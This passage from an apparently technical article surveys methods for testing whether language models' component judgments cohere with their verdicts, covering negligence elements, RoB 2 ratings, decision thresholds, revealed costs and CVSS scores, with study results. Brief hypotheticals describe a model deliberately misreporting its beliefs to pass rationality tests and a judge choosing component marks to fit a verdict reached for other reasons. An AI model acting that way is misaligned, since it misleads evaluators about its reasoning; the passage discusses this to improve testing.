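| Two | not liable | 9.1% | 16.5% |
| One | not liable | 5.2% | 10.7% |
| None | not liable | 5.0% | 10.1% |

If each answer has a 5% chance of flipping and all three elements are present, the probability that none of the three element answers flips is 0.95³ = 0.857. In that case, the formula fails only if the verdict flips, which adds 0.857 × 0.05 = 0.043. If at least one element answer flips, the formula fails if the verdict does not flip, which adds 0.143 × 0.95 = 0.135. The total probability of failure is 0.178. For a checklist of 20 items that should all pass, the same calculation gives 63%.

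The tester can estimate the flip rate, f, by asking each question twice, since the two answers disagree with probability 2f(1 − f). Rao and Callison-Burch's three judges changed between 7.4% and 13.8% of their answers on an identical rerun, which implies flip rates of about 4% to 7.5%. At those rates, a model with perfectly consistent views would appear to break the negligence formula in 14% to 25% of the cases where it considers all three elements present. Rewording the repeated question or putting an irrelevant sentence before it is better than repeating it exactly. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) uses these changes to test whether an answer is stable. As with the help-desk checklist, the tester should check each set of answers before taking any majority vote.

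### The preface paradox

Careful reasoning can also produce a violation. In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson described an author who believes every statement in his book but writes in the preface that it surely contains mistakes. His beliefs can't all be true, yet each seems reasonable.

A model's yes-or-no answers can break the formula even when the probabilities behind them are coherent. Suppose a model considers each element of negligence 75% likely, independently of the others, and answers yes to anything above 50%. It accepts duty, breach and harm. But the probability of all three is 0.75³, or about 42%, so it denies liability.

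This defence covers only a model that accepts every part and rejects the whole. The whole can't be more likely than any of its parts, so a model that finds liability but denies a breach can't be applying a single threshold to coherent probabilities. The defence also fails when the model gives each part a high enough probability. If each of three elements has a probability above 5/6, then by the Fréchet bounds the probability of all three is above 1/2. When a model accepts every part and rejects the whole, the tester should therefore ask for its probabilities before calling the verdicts inconsistent.

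The wording of a legal test can also remove the defence. Civil courts commonly ask whether each element is more likely than not, and a claimant who proves every element wins. If the prompt defines liability this way, each atom states that an element has been proved, not that it is true, so a model that finds all three elements proved must find the defendant liable.

### Choosing what to count

Violations can be rare overall and still affect many documents. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), four judges sometimes had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The overall violation rate was 0.8% to 4.1%, depending on the judge and criterion, but 33% to 67% of documents had at least one violation. The share of documents affected matters more to someone who needs a consistent ranking for each document.

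Overlapping rules can also inflate a count of inconsistencies. *Time as Structure* (2026) asks models six questions about whether a legal claim met its deadline, including the deadline, the number of days late and the verdict. It tests four relations among the answers and leaves out a fifth because it follows from three of the others. One of the four compares the answers to two differently worded questions about whether the claim was in time. A model that breaks only that relation is probably sensitive to wording rather than making an arithmetic mistake.

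### From BeliefBank to legal decisions

In an early study, *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) collected 12,525 simple statements about 85 animals and plants, along with 2,612 rules such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". They asked Macaw, a question-answering model, whether the statements were true. Macaw's answers followed 72.5% of the rules whose "if" part it had accepted. It also said yes too readily, for example accepting that a poodle is a bathroom.

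The researchers then repaired the answers with a constraint solver. Each answer has a weight based on Macaw's confidence, and each rule has a penalty. The solver searches for the set of answers that minimizes the total weight of overturned answers plus the penalties for broken rules. For example, Macaw answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Overturning "plant" would have conflicted with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree, so the solver overturned "vertebrate".

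The solver raised consistency from 72.5% to 96.0% and raised F1, an accuracy score that penalizes both false alarms and misses, from 69.3 to 85.8. But it also changed the correct answer "a rat is not a cat" to "a rat is a cat", because several weak rules about tails and catching mice outweighed a strong one. Only the 72.5% is evidence about Macaw's own coherence, since the 96.0% describes Macaw and the solver together.

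BeliefBank depended on rules that people had selected. In *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) instead used another model to judge whether one answer entails or contradicts another, and passed those judgments to a similar solver. Their method, ConCoRD, made question-answering models more consistent and more accurate. However, the best entailment model seemed to vary by subject, and its mistakes can look like contradictions in the answers.

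In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr argued in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that consistency tests can expose errors even when no human is good enough to grade the answers. They applied the idea to chess positions, forecasts and legal decisions. In one case, an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record. This check compares two overall verdicts using the rule that a worse record shouldn't help the defendant, so it doesn't need component judgments.

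Angelica Chen and colleagues compared parts with wholes more directly in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, also from 2023. They had a model solve one step of a problem, then replaced that step with the model's answer. If a model calculates 3 × 4 as 13, for example, its answer to (3 × 4) + 5 should equal its answer to 13 + 5. They called this agreement *compositional consistency* and found that several GPT-3 and GPT-4 models often lacked it.

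### Risk-of-bias ratings in 2026

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, tested models on every level of RoB 2, a tool for rating clinical trials. Its overall rating is normally the worst of five domain ratings, and a fixed decision map derives each domain rating from the answers to a set of short questions, 22 in all. Ten models rated 626 trial results, once each. In the published examples, the model gives its answers and the domain rating in a single reply, so the answers it had to combine were available to it.

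| Model | Domain ratings that follow from the answers | Cases where all five follow | Overall ratings that follow from the domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.6% | 46.8% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.9% | 38.9% | 94.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 37.1% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.2% | 31.7% | 100% |
| GPT 5.1 | 78.7% | 28.1% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.1% | 5.6% | 100% |

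Llama's overall ratings always followed from its domain ratings, but its domain ratings often didn't follow from its answers, so a test of only the last step would have missed the inconsistency.

Huang and colleagues attribute the low figures for whole cases to errors that compound from step to step. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates for the five domain ratings were 95.1%, 58.5%, 87.9%, 97.5% and 99.1%. Their product is 47.2%, close to the observed 46.8%, so an error in one domain doesn't seem to make errors in the others more likely. Most of the loss comes from the 58.5% domain, which covers departures from the planned treatment.

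The formula for that domain may be partly at fault. In one example, Gemini answered that patients and staff knew who was receiving which treatment, that no departures from the plan resulted, and that the analysis was appropriate. It rated the domain "low risk", which the researchers count as a violation because their map gives "some concerns". Gemini's rating appears to be correct under the tool's official guidance, which counts such knowledge against a trial only if departures may have resulted. In another example, Gemini rated four domains "some concerns" and the trial "high risk" overall. The researchers also count this as a violation, although RoB 2 allows several concerns to add up to a high risk. The true violation rates are therefore probably lower than reported, by an unknown amount.

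### Checking written reasons against verdicts

A model's written reasons are also judgments about parts of a case, and a tester can check whether they support the verdict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 1,400 short programs, half of which had bugs, and asked whether each program met its specification. They then had GPT-4o label each pair of verdict and explanation as consistent, contradictory or unclear, and told it to ignore whether the code was correct.

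When the prompt asked for a verdict and an explanation, GPT-4o labelled as contradictory or unclear 24 of its own explanations and 185 of those from Gemini 2.0 Flash. If every program received an explanation, those are rates of about 2% and 13%. When the prompt also asked for a corrected program, GPT-4o's count rose to 39 and Gemini's fell to 128, although that prompt requested reasons only for rejections. GPT-4o's contradictions were mostly rejections with favorable reasons (93%), while Gemini's were mostly approvals with explanations that described faults (88%).

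Reasons that support a verdict can still be wrong. In one set of 164 correct programs, GPT-4o rejected 96 when it had to explain its verdicts and 43 when it gave only verdicts. Only 11 of its explanations for these programs and their buggy counterparts were contradictory or unclear, so at least 85 of the 96 mistaken rejections came with reasons that supported them.

Zhang and colleagues used a different auditor, GPT-OSS-120B, with instructions that resemble the negligence formula. The auditor counted a "true" verdict as consistent only if the explanation supported every required part of the criterion, and a "false" verdict as consistent if at least one part was missing or insufficient. It also treated vague explanations as inconsistent. In seven of eight settings, explanations supported true-or-false verdicts more often than they supported marks from 0 to 10. But the auditor had separate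 instructions for the two formats, which may explain some of the difference.

The auditor's mistakes affect these counts. Suppose 3% of explanations fail to support their verdicts, and the auditor catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of the sound ones. It will flag 7.25% of all explanations, and about two-thirds of its flags will be wrong. The tester can correct the total by having people label a sample to estimate both error rates: (0.0725 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 0.03. A model may also be too lenient when it audits itself. GPT-4o flagged its own explanations less often than any other model's, though this could also be because they were clearer.

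### Moral judgments within one framework

Turning free text into formulas introduces further errors. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) tested whether three small models remain consistent within a single moral framework. The researchers wrote four dilemmas and, for each framework, three prompts that suggested the framework without naming it. Gemini-based agents and human annotators translated the 108 answers into formal logic, with symbols for "obligatory" and "permissible", and the researchers compared the answers in pairs.

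Nine of 36 pairs conflicted in duty-based ethics, as did seven of 36 in utilitarianism, which judges actions by their outcomes. The paper's headline figure of 78% comes from just nine pairs, all about lying to a dying mother with dementia.

Even these counts may be too high. The three prompts for a dilemma stress different considerations, so a change of emphasis in the answer may be reasonable. In one worked example, the researchers treat two answers as conflicting because their accounts of what makes the choice right "do not completely align", although incomplete alignment is not a contradiction. In another, the translation turns a "morally correct" way of sharing library funds into an obligatory one. This creates a conflict with an answer that a different division may be justifiable, even though more than one division could be morally acceptable.

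### Coherence by degrees

Most considerations count for or against a conclusion without proving it or ruling it out. The philosopher Paul Thagard developed a theory of coherence for such cases. Pairs of propositions support or oppose each other to different degrees, and a reasoner divides the propositions into accepted and rejected ones. The best division, as far as possible, keeps supporting pairs together and separates opposing pairs. A deductive test shows only whether a set of answers is possible, while Thagard's approach ranks every division.

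Huntsman (2025), in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, uses language models to supply the weights, which run from −1 for strong opposition to +1 for strong support:

coherence = −(sum of the weights of all pairs that the division separates)

In one example, GPT-4o extracted propositions from the transcript of a February 2025 meeting between the American and Ukrainian presidents, and o3-mini rated how they fit together. Six propositions concerned how to end the war. Three favored diplomacy and an early ceasefire, and three held that Russia had broken past agreements and that a ceasefire would need guarantees. A computer scored all 32 ways to divide the six, and the highest-scoring division separated these two groups. It split three pairs with a weight of −1 and three with a weight of 0.5, for a score of 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. Accepting all six scored 0.

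The score is the same whichever group one accepts. Huntsman chose the group containing a statement he regarded as established fact, about Russia's occupation of Ukrainian territory and its broken agreements. All six statements might pass a deductive test together. One of the pairs weighted −1 combines the view that a ceasefire should come first with the claim that earlier ceasefires failed, and a person can hold both without contradiction.

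A tester could adapt this method by separately asking a model which propositions it accepts, then comparing the score of that split between accepted and rejected propositions with the best score possible under the model's own weights. A model that accepted all six would score 1.5 below the best. Because the ratings vary between calls, the tester should repeat them and check whether the gap remains. Huntsman now usually collects 25 to 50 sets of ratings and takes the median.

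## Testing risk levels and decisions against stated probabilities and stakes

A recommendation to act is also a yes-or-no verdict, but it depends on how likely each outcome is and how bad each mistake would be. A risk level such as "high" depends on the same quantities. The decision can be calculated from the model's probabilities and the stakes given in the prompt.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a model advises on whether to scan patients for a disease. The prompt says that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as scanning a healthy one, so we can count a miss as 2 and a needless scan as 1. If the probability of disease is p, not scanning has an expected cost of 2p and scanning has an expected cost of 1 − p. Scanning is better when

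2p > 1 − p, or p > 1/3

In general, the threshold is F/(F + M), where F is the loss from a false alarm and M is the loss from a miss.

A model that gives a probability of 0.45 and advises against the scan breaks this rule, because skipping the scan has an expected loss of 0.90 and doing it has an expected loss of 0.55. As with a violation of the chain rule, the inconsistency doesn't show whether the probability or the decision is wrong. The model may also have misinterpreted the losses.

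A third option can change which choice is best. If the model may refer the patient to a specialist at a loss of 0.4, referral has the lowest expected loss whenever p is between 0.2 and 0.6. At p = 0.45, referring the patient would be right and sending the patient home would still be wrong, so a tester has to record those two choices separately.

If the prompt doesn't state how bad each error is, a single decision can't show that a model is inconsistent. Refusing a scan at a probability of 0.45 is reasonable if a miss is less than 1.22 times as bad as a needless scan. But two decisions can conflict. Scanning a patient at 0.30 is reasonable only if a miss is at least 2.33 times as bad, so a model that does this can't consistently refuse another patient a scan at 0.45 if the ratio is the same for both.

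### Testing decisions without assuming the costs

*Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to many noisy decisions. The researchers gave four model configurations short descriptions of patients and asked about heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. In one call, they asked for the probability of the condition. In another, they asked whether the model could make a diagnosis and which one it would choose if it had to. They classified the answers to the second call as diagnosing the condition, ruling it out or deferring. Each setting had 200 cases, with five repetitions.

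Their main test checks whether the stated probability contains everything the model used about the patient's condition. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day but takes an umbrella only on the days when it rains knows more than the announcement reveals. If the model's stated probability leaves nothing out, then among patients with the same stated probability, the model's action and the true outcome should not help predict each other.

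All 16 combinations of model and medical setting failed a statistical test of this condition. To measure the size of the failures, the researchers predicted each patient's outcome from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the action together. Adding the action clearly reduced the squared error in eight of the 16.

The second test checks whether the model's choices change steadily with the stated probability. The researchers sorted the cases into five groups, from lowest probability to highest, and compared how often the model took each action. With only two actions, their measure would be the smallest rise in one action's share from one group to the next, so 0.10 would mean that the share rose by at least ten percentage points each time. With three actions, the calculation assigns each action a position from 0 to 1, choosing the positions that give the most favorable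 result. Nine combinations showed a steady change, and six were consistent with no change between some groups. Only Llama's choices on the fever cases moved in inconsistent directions.

In the third test, the researchers asked for the probability again and said they would score it by its squared error. The scoring changes the task but adds no information about the patient, so the answer should stay the same apart from ordinary variation.

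| Model | Error reduction from adding the action | Smallest step between groups | Change when the task changed | Variation between repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.063 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.052 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 0.112 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.074 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

These are averages over the four settings. Llama's probabilities shifted more than twice as much when the task changed as they did between repeats. The other models' shifts were no larger than their usual variation. All of these models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

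Noise in the stated probability could explain some of the failures on the first test, because the action can then add information that the stated probability lacks, just as length can when completeness scores are noisy. But noise doesn't explain Llama's result on diabetes, where its stated probabilities varied less between repeats than in any other combination, yet adding its actions reduced the error by 21% to 39%.

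The first two tests don't require knowing how bad the model considers a miss or a false alarm. An unusual weighting of these errors or risk aversion can't explain a failure on the first test, since both would affect the action only through the probability. Yamin and colleagues also prove that these two conditions are all that one can test from probabilities, actions and outcomes without assuming how the model weighs the errors.

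Because the tests assume so little, passing them shows only that a model's answers look like those of *some* rational agent with the stated beliefs, not that the model sincerely holds those beliefs. A model that gave random probabilities and took random actions would pass the first test. A model that ruled out disease more often as its stated probability of disease rose could pass the second, which doesn't specify which action suits a sick patient. A model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could pass both if it did so skilfully.

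The researchers also checked the law of total probability on the same patients. No model was consistently best, and models that did well on the decision tests didn't always do well on this one, so a tester who cares about both kinds of coherence has to measure both.

### Inferring the costs from the choices

If a model's decisions do depend on its probabilities, a tester can estimate the costs that best explain those decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for the same models and medical settings in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*. They assumed that the chance of each action is proportional to e raised to the negative of its expected cost. Suppose the fitted costs are 4 for a miss and 2 for a false alarm, and the model gives a 0.45 probability of disease. The expected cost is then 1.8 (0.45 × 4) for ruling out the disease and 1.1 (0.55 × 2) for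 diagnosing it. If those are the only two actions available, the model would, under this assumption, diagnose the disease in 67% of such cases.

Only the ratios between the penalties show how the model weighs its mistakes. Doubling all the penalties would leave the threshold at 1/3 and make the choices less random.

The researchers then asked each model what loss values it would use, and counted how often its actual decision had the lowest loss under different sets of values.

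| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its choices | Fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt | Fitted costs, with target costs in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 73.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 76.7% |

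The severity the models reported for each kind of error described their decisions poorly. They tended to say that a miss was much worse than a false alarm, by a larger ratio than their choices implied. This resembles the old finding that people misstate how much weight they give to different factors. Part of the gap in the table is unavoidable, though, because the fitted severities come from the same decisions they are used to explain.

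The fitted figures also look better than they should for models that rarely vary their action. In some settings, the models almost always deferred. A deferral penalty near zero reproduces that behavior almost perfectly but reveals very little about how the model weighs a miss against a false alarm.

When the prompt states target costs, the threshold rule becomes an instruction. The fitted ratios usually moved toward the targets, but some fell short and others overshot. They moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning, and more often for DeepSeek than for GPT-5 at either level. The last column of the table uses the costs fitted after the prompt, so it doesn't measure whether the model followed the instruction. To test that, one would apply the stated costs to the model's own probabilities and count the decisions that break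 the rule, much as Smolin and Wilder compared fitted thresholds with instructed ones.

Adding the model's own probability to the prompt made its decisions much easier to explain, up to 100% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. But it also made the models defer less, as if the penalty for deferring had increased. A similar shift occurred when the researchers supplied the true probability. Their predictions of how much this would improve the decisions, which assumed that the model's penalties stayed the same, correlated at −0.26 with the actual improvements. Refitting the penalties to the new decisions raised the correlation to 0.75. Showing a model a probability therefore changes how it decides as well as the information it has, which is a reason to ask for the decision in a separate call.

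### Sensitivity to expected utility

The softness of the choices can itself be the quantity of interest. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and expected utility is its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, measures how reliably an agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. The chance of each option is proportional to

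e^(α × expected utility)

If α is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as α grows, it chooses the best option more and more reliably.

Helzner estimated α for two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from their choices between insurance claims to investigate and between gambles on urns. Each model made about 300 choices at each of five temperatures. On the gambles, GPT-4o's α fell from 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at temperature 1.5. For two gambles that differ by 0.02 on the study's utility scale, this drop lowers the chance of choosing the better one from 90% to 74%. GPT-4o's α also fell on the insurance claims. The results for Claude were inconclusive, and on the claims the study could have detected a change only if it at least halved α over the temperatures tested.

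Unlike the threshold test, this method doesn't use stated probabilities. It estimates beliefs, utilities and α together from the choices, and the data determine the beliefs and utilities only weakly. A language model could therefore have a high α while its choices contradict the probabilities it reports. An aversion to gambles with unknown odds could also go unnoticed, since the statistical model can fit it as pessimistic beliefs. Helzner therefore uses α to compare conditions within a study, not as a general score for rationality.

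### Whether the stakes have one stable scale

The threshold rule also requires the stakes to stay the same across questions. In August 2026, Ford, Bahk and colleagues tested this in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* by asking six models how much a described person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

Researchers asked models about value in two ways. The first was to ask for the most a traveler would pay for each flight. Suppose a model answers $400 for flight X and $460 for flight Y, and the listed prices are $350 and $380. The traveler gains $50 from X and $80 from Y, so Y's price could rise by $30 before the two became equally attractive. The second way was to ask for that price increase directly. If the model answers $70, the two methods disagree by $40, or 11% of the average listed price.

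Each model answered 300 questions 15 times. The researchers divided the questions into nine groups, one for each combination of product and described person. In each group, they looked for a set of dollar values, one for each item, that could reproduce a model's average answers. For five models, they found no such set in any of the nine groups. For Qwen, they found none in four groups.

| Model | Conflicts between the two methods, out of 48 | Reversed preferences, out of 48 | Remaining error, flights | Remaining error, hotels |
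|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41 | 6 | 4.6% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37 | 4 | 2.1% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40 | 1 | 4.0% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 31 | 2 | 3.0% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 | 5 | 4.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 20 | 1 | 5.0% | 44.9% |

The errors are percentages of the listed prices and remain even with the best-fitting values. For apartments, they ranged from 1.6% to 6.1%. In a reversed preference, the two methods clearly favored different offers, so a program choosing for the traveler would have picked a different offer depending on the question. Most conflicts were about amounts and didn't change the preferred offer.

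Qwen had the fewest conflicts but the largest hotel errors, probably because its answers varied more between calls, which makes a persistent conflict harder to detect. The audit used one wording for each type of question, so some conflicts may come from the wording. It also assumed that an extra dollar matters equally at every price, which may not be true for someone on a tight budget. Even so, a tester who wants stakes in dollars should ask for them in at least two ways before using the answers in a threshold.

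### CVSS scores and their official formula

For risk levels, the clearest case is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. An assessor rates a flaw on eight metrics. Four describe how easy it is to exploit: where the attack can come from (AV), how complex it is (AC), what privileges it requires (PR) and whether a user has to do something (UI). Three describe the damage to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). The eighth, scope, records whether the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component's own security authority. Each rating except scope has an official weight, and if scope is unchanged and there is some damage, the score is

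6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)] + 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. For the worst rating on every metric but scope, this gives 5.87 + 3.89 = 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. If scope changes, a steeper formula gives 10.0. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are "medium", those from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high", and anything above that is "critical".

Because a fixed rule determines the score from the eight ratings, a model that gives both can be checked for consistency. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) recomputed scores from the models' ratings for reports that outside researchers had sent to software vendors. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 405B both gave every metric, including scope, its worst rating, yet gave a score of 9.8 instead of 10.0. DeepSeek relied on a value it recalled from an official calculator, while Llama made up a numerical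 weight for scope. The error was harmless in this case because both scores are classed as "critical".

*Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (Dixit, Dong and Li, 2026) measured how often such mismatches occur in Phi-3.5-mini, a small model with 3.8 billion parameters. On 2,000 published flaws, the model's stated score exactly matched the score implied by its own ratings 3.4% of the time, and its severity label matched its stated score 37% of the time. An exact match to a tenth of a point is a strict requirement for a small model without a calculator, but choosing the right label only requires comparing the score with three or four cutoffs.

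Replacing the model's verdicts with those implied by its ratings made its severity labels more accurate but its scores less accurate. The implied labels were right 43.5% of the time, compared with 20.8% for the labels it wrote. The implied scores differed from the official scores by 2.08 points on average, compared with 1.58 for the scores it stated. Only 2.4% of its sets of ratings were completely correct, so better arithmetic could not have fixed most of the errors.

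After Dixit and colleagues trained the model on official examples, its stated scores almost always matched its ratings. The ratings come before the score in those examples, which probably helped the model learn to derive the score from the ratings. The trained model still got the severity wrong on 30% of flaws, which means many of its ratings were wrong even though its scores matched them.

Other studies collect component ratings for different purposes. *From Description to Score* (2025) had six models rate the eight CVSS metrics but deliberately didn't ask for an overall score, so the ratings can't be compared with one. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, had nine models rate the severity, exposure and controllability of car hazards and then give the safety level that an industry standard derives from those ratings. They scored all the answers against engineers' labels. The same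 answers would allow a very clear test of whether each model's safety level follows from its own ratings, because the standard's table amounts to adding the three ratings as whole numbers. For example, a severity of 3, an exposure of 3 and a controllability of 2 add up to 8, which always means level B.

### A protocol for likelihood and severity

Many assessments calculate a risk level from likelihood and severity, but outside CVSS there seem to be no published tests of whether a model's overall risk level matches its own ratings of the two. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) multiplies a likelihood score by an impact score. According to *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024), the OWASP method for web applications first averages several ratings to get each score.

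Testers also need to check a stipulated rule for contradictions before they test a model against it. The judge's prompt in *Safe for Whom?* (2025) requires an overall safety score of 1 or 2 if likelihood and severity are both at least 5. It also requires a score of 2 or 3 if likelihood is at least 5 *or* severity is at least 6. Any case that meets the first condition also meets the second, so a score of 1 satisfies the first requirement but breaks the second. The tester would have to decide which requirement takes priority.

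A simple test could use expected loss. The prompt for the overall verdict defines the levels: "low" is an expected loss below $10,000 over the next year, "medium" is $10,000 to $100,000, "high" is $100,000 to $1 million, and "critical" is anything above that. Separate calls ask for the probability that the event happens within the year and the average loss if it does. Here are invented answers for one company:

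| Risk | Probability | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Implied level | Stated level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop theft | 30% | $20,000 | $6,000 | low | low |
| Payroll failure | 5% | $400,000 | $20,000 | medium | high |
| Supplier failure | 8% | $600,000 | $48,000 | medium | medium |
| Warehouse flood | 1% | $900,000 | $9,000 | low | medium |
| Data breach | 2% | $30 million | $600,000 | high | high |

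Rating payroll failure "high" is a violation, because its expected loss is only a fifth of the cutoff for that level. The model also gives supplier failure a lower level than payroll failure, even though supplier failure is both more likely and more costly. As with the two cities' tram lines, this looks wrong even without cutoffs or an agreed formula.

The flood case probably isn't a violation. If the model's probability estimates range from 0.8% to 1.5% across repeated calls, the expected loss ranges from $7,200 to $13,500, which falls on both sides of the cutoff between risk levels. The tester should count only cases where the implied level stays the same across the model's repeated answers, and report how many cases that excludes.

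The question about loss has to specify the average loss. Suppose a breach has a 90% chance of costing $100,000 and a 10% chance of costing $10 million. The typical loss is $100,000, but the average is $1.09 million. A model that reports the typical loss but bases its overall risk level on the average would appear to overstate the risk by a factor of about eleven.

### Why coarse bands create apparent violations

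Wisakanto and colleagues ask for broad bands because novel and rare AI risks have little or no historical data, so no one knows enough to justify an exact figure. Broad bands are reasonable for an assessment, but they make a coherence test harder to interpret.

Suppose the likelihood bands are 1–10% and 10–100%, and two risks both fall in the severity band from $1 million to $10 million. The first has a 9% chance of a $9 million loss, and the second has an 11% chance of a $1.1 million loss. The first has the larger expected loss, $810,000 against $121,000, so a model that rates it higher is right. A tester who sees only the bands would record a contradiction, because the second risk is in the higher likelihood band and the same severity band.

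Multiplying band numbers causes a different error. If each step up a five-point scale is a tenfold increase, a risk with a likelihood of 1 and a severity of 5 has about the same expected loss as one with 3 on both scales. Their products are 5 and 9, so a model that gives them the same level appears to break the rule. On such scales, the check should add the band numbers, which gives 6 for both. Multiplying them is appropriate only if a 4 means twice as much as a 2.

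Bands on the overall verdict have the same effect near a cutoff. Feng and colleagues show that changing one CVSS metric can move a flaw's score by as much as 1.4 points, enough to turn a "medium" into a "high". If a model rates that metric differently between calls, the level it gives in one call can disagree with its ratings from another, even if its judgments within each call are consistent. Wide bands can also hide real mismatches, as "critical" did for the two scores of 9.8.

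The safest approach is to ask the model for numbers and convert them to bands afterward. A tester who has only the bands can still check whether the overall risk level falls within the range of expected losses that those bands allow.

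## What coherence and incoherence show about faithfulness

People read component scores as the reasons for an overall score. When the overall score doesn't follow from them, it is tempting to conclude that the stated reasons aren't the real ones. The argument runs:

1. If the judge had computed its verdict from these component judgments by this rule, the verdict would equal the implied verdict, apart from noise.
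2. The two differ by more than noise.
3. So the judge did not compute its verdict from these component judgments by this rule.

The logic is sound, but it rules out only that the judge reached its verdict by applying that rule to those judgments. This shows unfaithfulness only if the judge presented the rule and the judgments as its reasons. The model that gave the tram line a 0.35 chance broke the chain rule, but it did not present that figure as a product of other probabilities, so its error isn't a false explanation.

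### Other explanations for a gap

The component judgments a tester collects may not be the ones behind the verdict. According to *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), an ideal judge gives the same verdict on a criterion whichever other criteria are in the prompt. Real judges often don't, as Rao and Callison-Burch's reruns showed. Suppose the help-desk judge gives politeness 8 in a separate call but would give it 4 if the prompt included the other criteria. An overall mark based on the 4 will look wrong to a tester who has only the 8. A mismatch between marks from separate calls is therefore weak evidence about the reasons stated in any one reply. To test those reasons, the tester needs marks and a verdict from the same reply. Even then, marks written after the verdict can't have caused it, although they may report internal assessments that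 did.

The list of components may also be incomplete. If length produced the help-desk judge's 4, for example, the list is missing length, and the judge's explanation is unfaithful only if it leaves length out too.

The judge may also combine its marks by a rule other than averaging. If it always reports its lowest mark as its verdict, the verdict will differ from the average on almost every reply, even though the marks fully determine it. Its explanation is then false only if it claims to have averaged the marks. Or the judge may have tried to average its marks and made an arithmetic mistake.

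A tester can find one kind of evidence without choosing a rule for combining the marks. Suppose two replies both get marks of 9, 8, 9 and 8, and the judge repeatedly gives one of them 4 overall and the other 8. No function of the four marks can return two answers for the same input, so something besides the marks must have affected at least one verdict. Rounding can hide small differences between marks, but it would rarely explain a four-point gap. The test of whether a stated probability contains everything a model used relies on the same idea. With a few thousand cases, a tester can search for such pairs of replies.

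### Why agreement doesn't prove faithfulness

Many processes can lead to the same numbers, so a gap of zero does not show that the judge's reasons are faithful. Suppose a prompt tells the help-desk judge to average its four marks, and the judge writes 9, 8, 9 and 6, which average 8. The table shows four ways the judge might arrive at an overall mark, and what it would report with each if a tester changed the 6 to a 2 and asked for the overall mark again.

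| Case | How the judge reaches its overall mark | Overall mark | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent and faithful | Adds the marks and divides by four | 8 | 7 |
| Coherent and unfaithful | Settles on 8 because a senior agent signed the reply, then picks marks that average 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Incoherent and faithful | Adds the marks and divides by five by mistake | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Incoherent and unfaithful | Gives 4 because the reply is long, but cites only the four marks | 4 | 4 |

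A coherence test uses only the overall marks from before the edit, so it can't distinguish a judge that averages its component marks from one that picks them to fit its overall mark. If the second judge picked marks this way for every reply, a regression would have an R-squared of 1. As Hoffman warned, an equation can reproduce judgments without describing the process behind them. The halo effect can also produce this agreement without deliberate matching.

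### High R-squared without sensitivity

Bhat and Varma used regressions to reproduce the judges' overall scores from their component scores, with an R-squared of at least 0.755. To test whether the judges had built the overall scores from those components, they degraded one trait of a text at a time, using four models, three prompts and four datasets. They concluded that component scores can predict an overall score well even if the overall score doesn't respond to a change in one component as the fitted weights imply.

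The choice of rubric accounted for 38.4% of the variance in how the judges' scores combined, while the choice of model accounted for 2.2%. If the fit between component scores and totals reflected how each model reasons, we would expect larger differences between models, although four models is a small sample. Asking for five scores and a total may be enough to lead most models to write numbers that fit together.

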